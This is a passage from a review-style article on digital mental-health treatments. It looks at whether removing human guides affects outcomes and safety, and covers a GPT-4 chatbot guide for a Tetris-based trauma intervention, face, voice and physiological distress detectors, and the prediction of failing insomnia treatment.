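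The scores for post-traumatic stress are more worrying. In the unguided group, the average rose from 17.9 before treatment to 22.2 just after it, then fell back to 17.8 at follow-up. In the guided group, it stayed at about 16 throughout. The exercises may have brought up painful memories that therapists helped the guided patients cope with. The difference could also be due to chance, because the researchers tested several secondary outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, and about a quarter of the people who gave a score before treatment did not give one just after it.

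Physical symptoms increased by at least half in five guided patients and eight unguided ones. Maroti and colleagues report these 13 cases as 8.4% of the 154 participants, but only 107 people completed the symptom questionnaire both before and after treatment, and the rate among them is 12%. We can learn almost nothing about the guide's effect from a difference of three cases. If the true rates were as far apart as the observed ones, a trial would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

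Patients also attributed 591 negative effects to the treatment, including greater sadness and unpleasant memories. The researchers note that some of these effects may be a useful part of the therapy, since patients are facing feelings they had avoided. That is plausible, but a rising symptom score cannot show whether a particular patient is working through those feelings or getting worse. A therapist who reads the patient's writing and can ask about it has a better chance of telling the difference.

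### Adding AI feedback to an unguided course

Software might supply some of the missing feedback. To test this, Sekizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes*, randomly assigned 1,187 adults in Japan to an unguided course with AI feedback, the same course without it, or a waiting list. Each week, people taking the course watched a 15-minute video and filled in a record of a situation and their thoughts and feelings about it. In the AI version, an animated character responded sympathetically to what they wrote and gave advice, for example when someone entered a feeling where a thought belonged. In the other version, it gave only neutral responses such as "Uh-huh". Participants did not know which version they had.

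The AI feedback kept more people doing the exercise. About half of each group did it in the first week. By the sixth week, participation had fallen to around 30% without AI feedback, but was still a little over 40% with it. As in the student trial, greater participation did not improve symptoms. Three months after the course, the average PHQ-9 score was 7.4 with AI feedback, 7.2 without it and 7.9 on the waiting list, and these differences could all be due to chance. Participants had started with an average score of 8.7, which indicates mild symptoms, and Karyotaki and colleagues' results suggest that even a human guide would have added little for many of them.

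The random comparison between the two versions supports a modest effect of the AI feedback as a whole. So and colleagues credit the character's sympathy for the higher participation. People who received a sympathetic message in the first week had about ten times the odds of continuing every week afterwards. This is much weaker evidence than the random comparison, because the AI could only respond to people who did the first exercise, and anyone who does the first exercise is more likely to do the second.

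The trial provides little evidence about current AI guides because its system compared what users wrote with a collection of past responses and was not an LLM chatbot. The ethics approval number, 20150807, suggests that the study was planned around 2015. The trial had no human-guided group, so it cannot show how much of a human guide's effect the software reproduced. Its safety evidence is also limited. The researchers report no serious adverse events, but a technical fault destroyed the symptom scores from individual sessions, so they could not check whether anyone got worse during the course and then recovered.

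### Who is still there in an unguided treatment?

"Unguided" treatment can still involve people. In their 2021 analysis, Karyotaki and colleagues counted a treatment as unguided even if it came with technical help. The three recent trials each varied the feedback and left other safeguards in place.

| Trial | What the trial varied | What both versions kept | Who could not take part |
|---|---|---|---|
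| Koelen and colleagues | Personal feedback from a counsellor or automatic messages | A diagnostic interview by phone, reminders, replies to practical questions, calls after suicide alerts | People at high risk of suicide, with bipolar or psychotic disorders, or already in psychological treatment for anxiety or depression |
| Maroti and colleagues | Weekly feedback from a therapist or none | Two earlier video interviews, weekly symptom questionnaires, staff who followed up reports of worsening | People with pronounced suicidal thoughts, psychosis or substance abuse |
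| So and colleagues | AI feedback or neutral automatic responses | Automatic email reminders twice a week | People with severe suicidal thoughts, schizophrenia, dementia or substance dependence |

In the two trials with human guides, the unguided patients went without a person's comments on their work and regular encouragement. They still had people who could respond to an emergency and a research team responsible for them. The results suggest that written feedback adds little to symptom improvement when somebody is still monitoring patients for danger. They do not show what would have happened if 71 students had triggered an alert and nobody had phoned them.

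Contact before treatment may matter too. Across trials of internet treatment for depression, the level of support during the course seems to make little difference when someone has interviewed or referred the patient beforehand, and more when nobody has. An interview may make people feel that someone expects them to do the work. It also filters out some people who would struggle alone. A service that lets anyone download a course and start should not assume its users will do as well as unguided patients in a trial that interviewed everyone first.

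Excluding people at high risk is sensible, but it removes the patients who are most likely to need a guide's vigilance. It also makes serious events even rarer in trials that are already too small to compare them. If one in 200 patients attempted suicide during guided treatment, and removing the guide doubled the rate to one in 100, a trial would need about 4,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The two groups together would include more people than Karyotaki and colleagues' whole analysis, and only five of the 39 trials in that analysis compared guided and unguided treatment directly.

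## What happened when an AI guide replaced the human in a trauma intervention?

A guide who stays with someone while they recall a trauma is harder to replace than the students' counsellors, who wrote their feedback days after the work was done. In 2024, deBettencourt and colleagues tested ANTIDOTE, a system that replaces the guide in the Tetris-based trauma treatment with a chatbot and an eye tracker. They published the experiment in December 2025. The whole treatment fits into one session, so we can trace what happened to each of the guide's tasks.

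### The treatment and its guides

The imagery-competing task intervention targets intrusive memories, which are distressing images of a trauma that come back against the person's will. A nurse, for example, may keep seeing a young patient's eyes at the moment the ventilator goes on. The person being treated briefly recalls one of these images, then plays Tetris using mental rotation for about 20 minutes.

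Researchers think that recalling a memory leaves it open to change for a while. Mentally rotating Tetris blocks during that time uses the same limited capacity for mental pictures that the remembered image needs, so the image should be stored again in a weaker form and intrude less often. If so, Tetris should work better after a reminder of the memory than alone. Beckenstrom, Bonsall and colleagues (2026), in *A digital imagery-competing task intervention for stopping intrusive memories*, cite a laboratory experiment in which a reminder followed by Tetris was more effective than Tetris alone by 0.71 standard deviations.

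People can get either half of the task wrong, by dwelling on the memory or by playing for points without using mental rotation. *A guided single session intervention to reduce intrusive memories of work-related trauma* (Kanstrup, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes how a guide helps. Videos did much of the teaching in the trial, but a researcher stayed on the phone or a video call for the whole session. The researcher helped the participant list their intrusive memories in a few words each and pick one to work on. Participants took three short quizzes on the task and rated their distress three times, from 0 to 10. The guides had trained through an online course, role-play and observed sessions with feedback. The article gives no rule for responding to a high distress rating, so guides presumably used their own judgement.

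The human guides need not be clinicians. Beckenstrom and colleagues did not require them to have a mental health qualification. Psychology students without specialist training guided the eight women in *Reducing Intrusive Trauma Memories Using a Brief Mental Imagery Competing Task Intervention*, a case series from Iceland.

After a guided first session, participants in Beckenstrom and colleagues' study used the treatment alone about seven times on average, calling up a memory each time. An earlier case series, *Reducing the Number of Intrusive Memories of Work-Related Traumatic Events*, was more cautious. Its participants could play Tetris alone after a memory had intruded, but they were deliberately reminded of a memory only when they were with a researcher.

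### How well the human-guided version works

Some of the first patient trials took place in emergency departments. In *Preventing intrusive memories after trauma via a brief intervention*, Iyadurai, Blackwell and colleagues (2017) treated people on the day of a road accident. Over the next week, these patients had 62% fewer intrusive memories than a comparison group. *Reducing intrusive memories after trauma via a brief cognitive task intervention* (2021) studied 41 Swedish patients with a wider range of traumas and found 48% fewer intrusive memories.

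Kanstrup and colleagues treated older memories. They randomly assigned 144 Swedish health-care workers to the treatment or to a podcast about philosophy. Both groups had a guide. Five weeks later, the typical (median) participant had one intrusive memory per week in the treatment group and five in the podcast group. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress were also lower in the treatment group for the next six months. Participants' expectations probably don't explain these differences, because they had expected less from the treatment than from the podcast.

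Beckenstrom and colleagues' trial, published in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, had similar results in 99 British health-care workers. In the fourth week, the median number of intrusive memories was 0.5 with the treatment and 5 with either a music-listening task or usual care. Only 26 of the 40 people in the treatment group supplied diary entries for that week, compared with 31 of the 39 music listeners and 19 of the 20 people in usual care. The result held when the researchers filled the gaps with group averages, but that assumes that people who stopped replying did about as well as those who continued. For ethical reasons, the researchers could not follow up those who withdrew.

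The treatment also failed in a trial with psychiatric patients. Kehyayan, Thiel and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of a visuospatial interference intervention on posttraumatic intrusions*, studied 38 German outpatients, 34 of whom had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Their traumas had happened almost 14 years earlier on average. Each patient chose three intrusive memories. One memory was treated with Tetris, another was paired with a comparison task (reading a Wikipedia article about postage stamps), and the third was left untreated. Patients did the two tasks in random order, two weeks apart. The memory treated with Tetris came back only about 5% less often than the one paired with the Wikipedia article, a difference that chance could explain.

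Kehyayan and colleagues suspect that the effect of one task spilled over onto the other memory. Patients who played Tetris first did report about a third fewer intrusions of both memories. But patients who read first and played Tetris two weeks later reported only 4% fewer intrusions of the memory they had targeted with Tetris, which spill-over does not easily explain. The reminder is another possible reason, because these patients spent about ten minutes writing down the memory as vividly as they could, whereas the health-care workers used a few words.

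Emily Holmes, who developed the treatment and founded a company that holds its trademark, is an author of all five of these trials, including the one that found no benefit. The maker of the software platform sponsored the British trial and employed several of its authors.

### A film in place of a trauma

deBettencourt and colleagues went back to the laboratory and used the trauma film method. Healthy volunteers watch footage of injury and death, do some task, and then keep a diary of any images from the film that come back to them. In *Key Steps in Developing a Cognitive Vaccine against Traumatic Flashbacks* (2010), for example, 60 volunteers watched such a film, waited half an hour, and then spent ten minutes on Tetris, a pub quiz or nothing. The film reliably lowered their mood.

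The method gives researchers a great deal of control because everyone sees the same events at the same time, but its results vary between laboratories and don't always apply to patients. *Development and testing of TraumaGameplay* tested a gaming app with this method and did not confirm the benefits that earlier studies had reported for Tetris. *Visuospatial Working Memory Tasks May Not Reduce the Intensity or Distress* found that Tetris did not make the memories less intense or distressing than a control condition did. People may therefore have fewer intrusive memories but find the remaining ones just as painful.

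### The ANTIDOTE session

The volunteers were 100 adults from the San Francisco Bay Area, aged 18 to 65. Each sat alone in a quiet room, facing a screen with an eye tracker below it. A webcam filmed them, and an ear clip measured their pulse. The chatbot told them to imagine that the events they were about to see were happening to themselves or someone they cared about. They then watched 11.5 minutes of video clips that included car accidents, war footage and an open leg fracture.

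After a ten-minute rest, on-screen text reminded the volunteers of the film by asking them to picture their worst moments from it and describe each in five to seven words. They listed about six moments on average. Half of them, chosen at random, then played a block puzzle like Tetris for 15 minutes, with instructions to rotate the pieces in their minds and not worry about the score. The other half listened to a radio podcast about classical piano.

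The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4 with a custom prompt and no further training. It held up to five conversations with each volunteer, covering how to watch the film, how to play the game, what an intrusive memory is, why the diary mattered and how to fill it in. If a volunteer's summary of a step left out a key point, the chatbot explained what was missing and asked for another attempt. Volunteers could ask questions at any time.

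Each conversation started with no record of the previous ones. This kept the chatbot from detecting that there were two groups, which is good experimental practice. It also meant that if a volunteer had mentioned feeling shaken by the film, the chatbot could not have taken this into account in the next conversation.

### Fewer intrusive memories, but compared with what?

Over the following week, volunteers who had played the game recorded an average of 11.62 intrusive memories, about 45% fewer than the 21.00 recorded by podcast listeners. The difference was 0.49 standard deviations, and one this large would arise by chance about once in a hundred trials. This was the only result the researchers had predicted in a registered plan. Removing diary entries that did not fit the definition of an intrusive memory hardly changed the difference.

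A measure taken during the session showed no difference between the groups. Shortly after the game or podcast, volunteers watched digits flash past for about eight minutes, with blurred stills from the film behind a third of them, and pressed a key whenever a memory intruded. The game group reported an average of 51.10 intrusions and the podcast group 48.04. The game's effect may take hours to develop, while the memory is stored again. The task may also measure something else, since 50 memories prompted by pictures in eight minutes are very different from 16 in a week of ordinary life. Or the game may have affected what people bothered to write down more than how often the memories came back.

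Both groups had the AI guide, so the experiment compared a game with a podcast. It shows that the treatment can work when a chatbot gives the instructions, but not whether the chatbot did better than a page of text or worse than a person, because no group had either of those. Three earlier laboratory experiments with human guides found reductions of 52%, 54% and 70%. deBettencourt and colleagues found a 45% reduction, the lowest of the four, and call it similar to the earlier results, which is fair given how much such results vary.

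A trial comparing AI and human guides directly would need many more volunteers. Even if the two were equally good, it would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out that an AI guide reduces the benefit by more than a quarter of a standard deviation, about half the effect found here.

### How well the chatbot taught

Two people graded more than 400 of the conversations on a scale from 0 to 6, adapted from one that trainers had used for human guides. The mean was 4.01, which means competent with minor problems. The conversation about the game, on which the treatment most depends, scored 4.00. deBettencourt and colleagues say that trained human guides should ideally reach the top score, but do not report what human guides scored.

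The chatbot's main fault was that it was too strict about paraphrases. The researchers want a future version to discourage people from copying its instructions, since a copied instruction passes the check without showing that the person has understood it. Language models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, so the score probably underestimates how well an AI guide can instruct people.

The diaries suggest that most people understood what to record, since the researchers had to exclude only 8% of the 1,631 entries. Another model, GPT-4o, graded the same conversations and gave almost the same mean score as the human graders, 4.08. But its scores for individual volunteers matched theirs only moderately (a correlation of 0.52). A service could probably use such a grader to track its average quality, but should not rely on it to find individual patients who were badly taught.

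None of this shows whether people rotated the blocks in their minds, so the researchers used the eye tracker to look for signs of that effort.

### Reading effort from the pupil

Pupils widen when people think hard, and psychologists have used pupil size to measure mental effort since at least the 1960s. In the experiment, the players' pupils were clearly larger during the game than during the rest period, and grew as the game got faster. The podcast listeners' pupils barely changed.

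Across the two groups, people with larger pupils during the task had fewer intrusive memories that week (a correlation of −0.31). This is weak evidence that effort helps. The game both widened pupils and reduced intrusive memories, so the two would be correlated even if trying harder made no difference. Among the players alone, pupil size during the game did not reliably predict the number of intrusive memories.

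Larger pupils during play were associated with fewer intrusive memories only when the researchers added pupil size during the reminder to the same statistical model. In that model, larger pupils during the reminder were associated with more intrusive memories. The two effects were similar in size and opposite in direction, so the model was in effect measuring how much more a person's pupils widened for the game than for the reminder. This is a sensible measure because some people's pupils react strongly to everything. But the finding comes from an exploratory analysis of 45 people and only just passed the usual statistical threshold.

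deBettencourt and colleagues interpret pupil size as effort in both phases, and suggest that the best approach may be to recall the memory lightly and then play hard. They acknowledge that pupils also respond to emotional arousal and to brightness. Volunteers whose pupils widened while they listed the worst moments of a film may have been upset, not working hard. The result would then mean that people whom the reminder upset more had more intrusive memories afterwards. Those two readings call for different responses from a guide, who might tell a person who is trying too hard to keep the list short, but would need to check on a person who is upset.

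A smaller worry is that the researchers did not control the brightness of the screen, though they kept the room lighting constant. They argue that this would have obscured the link between pupil size and difficulty rather than created it, which is true as long as the screen did not get darker as the game sped up. Arousal could also produce the same link, because a faster game is more exciting.

The British trial offers some support for keeping recall light and concentrating on the game. When Beckenstrom and colleagues looked back at their data, they found that a memory was more likely to be gone the next day if the person had recalled it less vividly and scored higher at Tetris. The long, vivid reminder in Kehyayan and colleagues' unsuccessful trial fits this pattern. These comparisons were also made after the fact, but the British team needed only a rating from 1 to 5 and a game score, which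 any phone could collect without an eye tracker.

### What became of the guide's functions

Instruction is the only one of the guide's functions that ANTIDOTE carried out in full.

| Function | Human-guided sessions in the health-care trials | ANTIDOTE |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing and checking understanding | Videos and quizzes, with a guide to answer questions | The chatbot explains, asks for a summary and corrects it |
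| Watching for non-verbal distress | The guide hears the participant and, on video, sees them | A webcam, an eye tracker and a pulse sensor record for later analysis |
| Tracking engagement | The guide is present during the session | The eye tracker records pupil size, which researchers analyse afterwards |
| Responding in the session | The guide can respond at once; the Swedish trial also took three distress ratings | No response to distress described |
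| Following symptoms afterwards | Diaries, questionnaires and reports of adverse events | A seven-day diary with daily email reminders |
| Deciding when to escalate | The guide can question the participant and ask a supervisor | No procedure described |
| Being answerable | The research team | The research team |

deBettencourt and colleagues conclude that AI can deliver both instruction and engagement monitoring "without human involvement". For instruction, the experiment bears them out. For monitoring, the equipment collected a signal during the session, but people worked out what it meant afterwards, and nothing in the session depended on it. The game did speed up or reset according to how well someone played, but it would have done the same for a player in tears. The researchers themselves present live adjustment as a future step.

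One volunteer did not finish the last conversation because of "lack of engagement and falling asleep". A guide on a video call would have noticed, but ANTIDOTE used a webcam only to record footage that researchers could check later for this kind of problem.

Distress got less attention than effort. Volunteers rated their sadness, depression and hopelessness before and after the film, but the article mentions no such rating after the reminder or the game. It also describes no trigger for the system to slow down, offer grounding or stop. Two other people withdrew before finishing, and the article does not say why. They may have been bored or short of time, but if a trauma patient left halfway through, a guide would want to phone them and find out.

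The researchers kept the chatbot out of the reminder because people might disclose sensitive information there. This protects privacy and avoids the risk of a chatbot responding badly to an account of a trauma. But patients are also most likely to become upset during the reminder, when ANTIDOTE volunteers had only on-screen text and no person or chatbot to turn to.

These gaps are reasonable in an experiment with healthy adults who agreed to watch an unpleasant film. They also have little to do with GPT-4's limits, because a much better model in the same design would explain the game more smoothly but still take no part in the reminder.

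### Could a trauma patient use it alone?

The case for trying an AI guide is stronger than the list of gaps suggests. Participants in the health-care trials already did the treatment alone after one session, including the reminder, and about half of those in the British trial probably had PTSD when they started. Kanstrup and colleagues report that participants did not find the task upsetting. If the reminder lasts seconds and uses only a few words, it may rarely cause distress that a guide would need to respond to.

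It is hard to say how rare serious adverse events are. Across the two health-care trials, about 103 people completed a guided treatment session, and the researchers attributed no serious adverse event to it. With so few people, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. All of them had a human guide for the first session, when people learn to keep the reminder short and find out how they react to it, so their success in repeating the treatment alone doesn't show that they could have started without a guide.

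ANTIDOTE cannot establish how trauma patients would respond to the AI guide. Its volunteers recalled scenes involving strangers that they had seen less than half an hour earlier, and the study excluded people who had recently experienced trauma. A patient may have several memories of an assault or a child's death, and may still live or work where it happened. The experiment therefore justifies a trial of the AI guide with trauma patients only if a person watches the first session and can step in.

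Both health-care teams suggest that future research test a version without the guided session. deBettencourt and colleagues want more laboratory work first, then tests with people who have been through real trauma. An independent test would be especially useful because three of the paper's four authors hold shares in Ruby Neurotech, the company that developed ANTIDOTE, and the fourth is Holmes. As of December 2026, PubMed, the main index of medical research, appears to list no follow-up study.

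## What can sensors and questionnaires reveal about distress and engagement?

ANTIDOTE's sensors recorded volunteers' faces, pupils and pulse, but no software interpreted the recordings during the session. Other researchers have built systems meant to detect how a person feels, or whether a treatment is failing, while there is still time to act. The important test of such a system is its performance with people and settings absent from its training data, because a model can do very well at one clinic by learning the quirks of that clinic's patients or microphones, and then do badly at the next.

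Many studies report performance as the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the problem than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

### Faces

Software that infers emotions from faces usually finds points such as the corners of the mouth in each video frame, works out which facial muscles have moved, and compares the pattern with labelled examples to assign a label such as "fear". Assigning the label is the weak step because it assumes that each feeling has its own pattern of facial movement.

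*Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* reports the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's conclusion that one feeling can produce several expressions, and several feelings can produce the same one. In one experiment the article describes, people watched the scene from *The Shining* in which Jack Nicholson is about to attack his wife with an axe. Of the 14 viewers who reported only disgust, one made the standard disgusted face. None of the 11 who reported surprise made the standard surprised face. In another experiment, people smiled during both a frustrating task and a delightful one.

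Even professional actors use different facial expressions to portray the same emotion. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors posed for photographs in response to detailed scenarios, and only fear, happiness and surprise produced moderately consistent faces. People also judged the photographs differently once they knew the scenario. A guide who knows that a patient is recalling an assault has context that software lacks if it sees only the face.

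However, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* recorded people's reactions to 2,185 videos and found that the average facial response to a video predicted the average feeling it produced. But individuals varied a great deal, and a guide needs to know how one particular patient feels. Many expressions were also subtler in Japan than in North America or Europe, so software trained mainly on American faces might underestimate a Japanese patient's distress.

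The usual scheme for coding facial movements does not normally include tears, as *More than just smiling* points out, so software built on it could miss crying. A camera may be more useful for simple observations, such as whether a patient is crying, has left the room or has fallen asleep. It could probably detect these, and a guide can act on them without knowing which emotion the patient feels.

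### Voices

Voice models are mostly used to detect depression, which tends to make speech slower and flatter, with longer pauses. The software measures features such as pitch range, loudness, pause length and tiny irregularities in how the vocal folds vibrate. A model then learns which combinations are more common in people with depression.

Menne, Dörr and colleagues (2026), in *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*, show that models that detect depression from speech can perform much worse at a new clinic. In earlier work at a hospital in Aachen, their model had distinguished depressed patients from healthy people with an AUC of 0.93. When they trained models on the Aachen recordings and tested them on people in Oldenburg, who did the same storytelling tasks in the same language, the AUC was 0.63. Pauses were a fairly reliable sign of depression at both sites.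 But when people told a negative story, vocal irregularities were greater in depressed patients than in healthy people at Aachen and smaller at Oldenburg. The researchers attribute this difference to recording conditions.

A much larger training set does not solve the problem. *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* (Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an open-source model trained on data from about 35,000 people. The model reached an AUC of 0.71 on two collections of interviews with adults from the general population, but on recordings of pregnant women, it did no better than chance (0.51) at identifying those with high scores on a version of the PHQ-9.

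The researchers also trained a model on the pregnant women's own voices and data about their neighbourhoods, but it did no better than chance either. It flagged 64% of the women with high depression scores and 62% of the others. If 15% of the women in a clinic were depressed, about 15% of the women it flagged would be too, so a flag would not help identify who was depressed.

The larger model did somewhat better (0.65) when Wiley and colleagues compared its scores with a different questionnaire, which asks more about sadness and crying and less about bodily symptoms. Pregnancy can cause tiredness and poor sleep without depression, so the model may have been detecting sadness, which the first questionnaire combined with symptoms like these. The researchers had not planned this comparison and had altered the second questionnaire, so the result still needs to be confirmed.

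For comparison, the PHQ-9 takes a few minutes, needs no microphone, and has a sensitivity and specificity of about 85% when researchers check it against a diagnostic interview. A voice model would be useful if it detected something that patients leave out of their answers, but a model trained on questionnaire scores is poorly suited to that. These models also estimate how depressed a person has been lately, not whether a patient has become distressed in the past minute.

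*Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) notes that most earlier research consisted of small studies in highly controlled settings. According to *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* (Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout, 2026), the clinical usefulness of these biomarkers depends on how researchers get people to speak and how they define the condition, as well as on accuracy.

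### Heart rate, sweat and brain signals

Bodily sensors respond within seconds, so they are better suited to detecting distress during a session. A wristband measures heart rate, electrodes on the skin detect small changes in sweating, and a cap or headband records electrical activity in the brain. All of these measures respond to arousal, or how activated the body is. Fear raises arousal, but so do effort and excitement, so a rise doesn't necessarily indicate distress. deBettencourt and colleagues had the same difficulty with pupil size.

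People can tell these states apart when asked. In *Augmenting self-guided virtual-reality exposure therapy for social anxiety with biofeedback*, Premkumar, Heym and colleagues (2024) had 73 socially anxious people give weekly speeches to a virtual audience for three weeks. Participants rated their arousal (feeling lively, energetic and alert) separately from their anxiety (trembling, a dry mouth, feeling panicked). About half also saw live readings of their heart rate and brain activity and tried to lower them. Their arousal ratings fell more than the other group's, but fear of public speaking improved in both groups, so lowering a bodily signal is not the same as treating the fear. Only 50 of the 73 completed all three sessions.

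Some systems also change the treatment in response to these signals. In *VRSPi*, Wriessnegger, Kiatthaveephong and colleagues (2026) put 21 healthy volunteers in a virtual basement with spiders. The system estimated each person's fear from heart rate and the difference in activity between the left and right sides of the front of the brain, and adjusted the size and number of spiders accordingly. The volunteers sat still and moved their eyes as little as possible because movement disturbs the brain signal, but a frightened patient is unlikely to do either. The researchers recommend cautious thresholds and a way for the therapist to overrule the system.

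They also describe an earlier system that adjusted virtual heights. It distinguished fear from relaxation 73% of the time and identified the right one of four fear levels 42% of the time, where guessing would give about 50% and 25%. In a treatment that updates every minute or so, it would make several mistakes per session. Showing an extra spider by mistake may not matter much, but a mistake about whether to continue with a traumatic memory would matter more.

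In *A Predictive and Adaptive Virtual Exposure Framework for Spider Fear*, Mohamed, Khan and colleagues (2025) used simpler rules that switched the system to a relaxation mode when heart rate or other signs of stress passed a preset threshold. Over seven sessions, the average heart rate of 55 people who were afraid of spiders fell by 17%, and they finished the tasks 21% faster. The study had no control group, so these changes could reflect practice, which makes people quicker and calmer at most games. None of the participants had a clinical diagnosis, and a trained operator supervised the sessions.

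A third approach leaves the interpretation to a person. *Study protocol for a randomized clinical pilot trial* describes a plan to show live heart-rate information to both patient and therapist during virtual-reality therapy for people who hear voices. The system compares each patient's heart rate with their own resting level, which it records for 15 seconds on a virtual beach. This accounts for differences in resting heart rate between people, but the therapist still has to decide what a rise means.

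In *Generative AI and Physiological Sensors for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder Exposure Therapy*, Correia (2025) showed AI-generated images to patients with a fear of contamination and found no reliable difference in heart or sweat signals between the exposure images and neutral ones. Correia suspects that the images were too unrealistic to upset anyone, and the patients' comments support this. The recordings alone could not show whether the images failed to cause distress or the sensors failed to detect it.

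### Phones and watches

A phone or watch can record movement, location, sleep and screen use for weeks. A model can learn a patient's usual pattern and flag changes, such as a week of sleeping little and staying home. These data are therefore better suited to detecting gradual decline than distress during a task.

The data are just as ambiguous as a raised heart rate. A patient may spend a week at home because of depression, flu or an approaching exam, and a nurse who starts working nights will have an unusual sleep record however she feels. Such mistakes do little harm if the system only prompts a guide to ask how the patient is, but they do more if it changes the treatment by itself.

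### Asking the patient

The simplest way to monitor distress is to ask people to rate it. Software can collect ratings like those in Kanstrup and colleagues' trial as easily as a guide can, and it needs no model to interpret them.

Researchers often check their fear detectors against such ratings. In the virtual-heights experiment, participants rated their fear after each level, and the 73% accuracy measures agreement with those ratings. A detector judged this way can at best reproduce an answer that the person could have given in a few seconds. Its advantages are that it does not interrupt the task and still works when a patient cannot answer. Patients may also understate their distress to please the guide or finish the exercise sooner.

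The last item of the PHQ-9, which asks about thoughts of death or self-harm over the past two weeks, can trigger an automatic alert, much like the questions in Koelen and colleagues' trial. The alert is a reason to ask more questions, not a prediction of what the patient will do. It also depends on the patient filling in the questionnaire, so a crisis on Tuesday may go undetected until the next questionnaire at the weekend.

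Someone also has to be available to respond. Wiley and colleagues removed the suicide question from both questionnaires because people completed them online with no clinician involved, and the researchers had no adequate way to refer anyone who needed help. That was defensible for a study of voices, but a treatment that did the same would lose its most direct source of information about suicide risk.

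### When distress is part of the treatment

Exposure and trauma treatments usually cause some distress, and may need to. A monitor that raised an alarm at every sign of fear would interrupt the treatment just as it began to work. Mohamed and colleagues' relaxation mode carries this risk, because a patient might learn that a fast heartbeat makes the spiders go away.

The same applies to treatments that seem milder. Therapists treating insomnia often tell patients to spend less time in bed, so that they become tired enough to sleep through. In Forsell, Jernelöv and colleagues' *Proof of Concept for an Adaptive Treatment Strategy to Prevent Failures* (2019), 12% of patients reported that their sleep got worse when they started this. This known effect usually passes, so a worse week at that point is not a good reason to stop. A worse week near the end of treatment would be more worrying, and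 software could take this into account if it had a record of what the patient was doing that week.

During a session, the level of a patient's distress may be less informative than what happens next. Productive distress tends to ease, and it usually leaves the patient able to answer, aware of where they are and willing to continue. An overwhelmed patient may lose some or all of that. Mohamed and colleagues found that the speed at which spikes in heart rate and movement died away helped predict later improvement, beyond what the averages could. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that a monitor should follow the course of the distress and not just its peak.

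Dissociation is even harder to detect. A person who dissociates feels detached from their body or surroundings, and may look calm. Others shut down and stop responding. Heart rate may rise, stay level or fall, so a system that treats low arousal as a sign of safety could classify a patient as safe when they most need help.

Suppose a woman is describing a house fire aloud to an AI guide and goes silent mid-sentence for forty seconds. She may be concentrating on the memory, too frightened to speak, or dissociating. The table gives a plausible reading for each signal, though people vary.

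| Signal | She is concentrating | She is overwhelmed | She has dissociated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Eyes closed, frowning or tearful | Eyes closed, frowning or tearful | Blank, perhaps relaxed |
| Voice | Silence | Silence | Silence |
| Heart rate and sweating | Raised | Raised, perhaps further | Raised, level or low |
| Phone or watch | Little movement | Little movement, or restlessness | Little movement |
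| Distress rating | High, but she answers | Very high, or no answer | Low, or no answer |
| Suicide question | Last week's answer | Last week's answer | Last week's answer |
| Usage log | Exercise open, nothing new entered | Exercise open, nothing new entered | Exercise open, nothing new entered |

None of the passive signals clearly separates the first two cases, and dissociation can look like rest. The best way to tell them apart is to check whether she can respond when the guide asks if she is all right and where she is. Software could ask these questions after forty seconds of silence, which would catch all three cases without any need to recognise emotions. It does need to treat no answer as a possible emergency and a low rating as possibly unreliable.

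### Usage logs and failing treatments

Problems that build up over weeks are easier to measure. Every digital treatment records log-ins, time spent, pages opened and exercises completed. Software can compare a patient's usage log with the planned schedule, or combine it with questionnaire scores to predict who will drop out or fail to improve.

Forsell and colleagues' trial is the best evidence that such a prediction can help. It followed 251 patients at a Stockholm clinic through nine weeks of therapist-guided iCBT for insomnia. In the fourth week, each patient's therapist entered the patient's ratings into a spreadsheet, which compared them with cut-off values. For most patients the comparison was inconclusive, so the therapist also rated nine other things, such as whether the patient was behind schedule and what they thought of the homework. If the total was still inconclusive, the therapist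 and an insomnia expert decided together.

The procedure flagged 102 patients as likely to fail. The researchers randomly assigned half to carry on as before. The other half got a phone call of about 30 minutes, in which the therapist asked what was getting in the way and agreed on changes, usually phone support, printed materials or more reminders. The therapist could intensify the treatment but not add anything new. Patients did not know about the flags.

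Treatment counted as a failure if a patient's insomnia score fell by less than 8 points on a 28-point scale and ended at 8 or above. It failed for 32 of the 50 flagged patients whose treatment stayed the same and who supplied a final score. The reported odds ratio of 0.33 implies that it failed for about 18 of the 49 whose treatment changed. A therapist would have to adapt treatment for about four flagged patients to prevent one failure. Each patient took a little over an hour of extra time in total, so preventing one failure took roughly four hours.

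This effect is large even though the detector is imperfect. *Clinically sufficient classification accuracy and key predictors of treatment failure* reports that treatment also failed for 34 of the 149 patients who were not flagged. Among patients whose treatment did not change, the procedure flagged just under half of those whose treatment failed. The trial did not include patients who had quit by the fourth week, so it does not show how to predict or prevent early dropout.

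In the trial, flagged patients who continued with ordinary written guidance got less of their therapist's time than unflagged patients, because they completed fewer modules and so gave the therapist less to comment on.

The researchers gave extra support only to flagged patients, so we don't know whether it would have helped the others just as much. Therapists knew who had been flagged and may have tried harder as a result, and the trial did not follow patients after treatment ended. It excluded people with depression or suicidal thoughts that needed immediate attention, and too few patients deteriorated to show whether this approach prevents harm. The algorithm also omitted the suicide question from one of its questionnaires, so it was not a warning system for suicide risk.

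Therapists' judgement contributed to the predictions, but not much by itself. In a later analysis, therapists' ratings alone explained 16% of the variation in whether treatment failed, patients' ratings explained 47%, and the two together explained 56%. Some of the gain from combining them is expected, because adding measures to a model improves its fit to the same patients. Nearly all the useful measures were taken in the first three weeks of treatment rather than before it, and many reflected whether patients believed in the treatment and were doing it.

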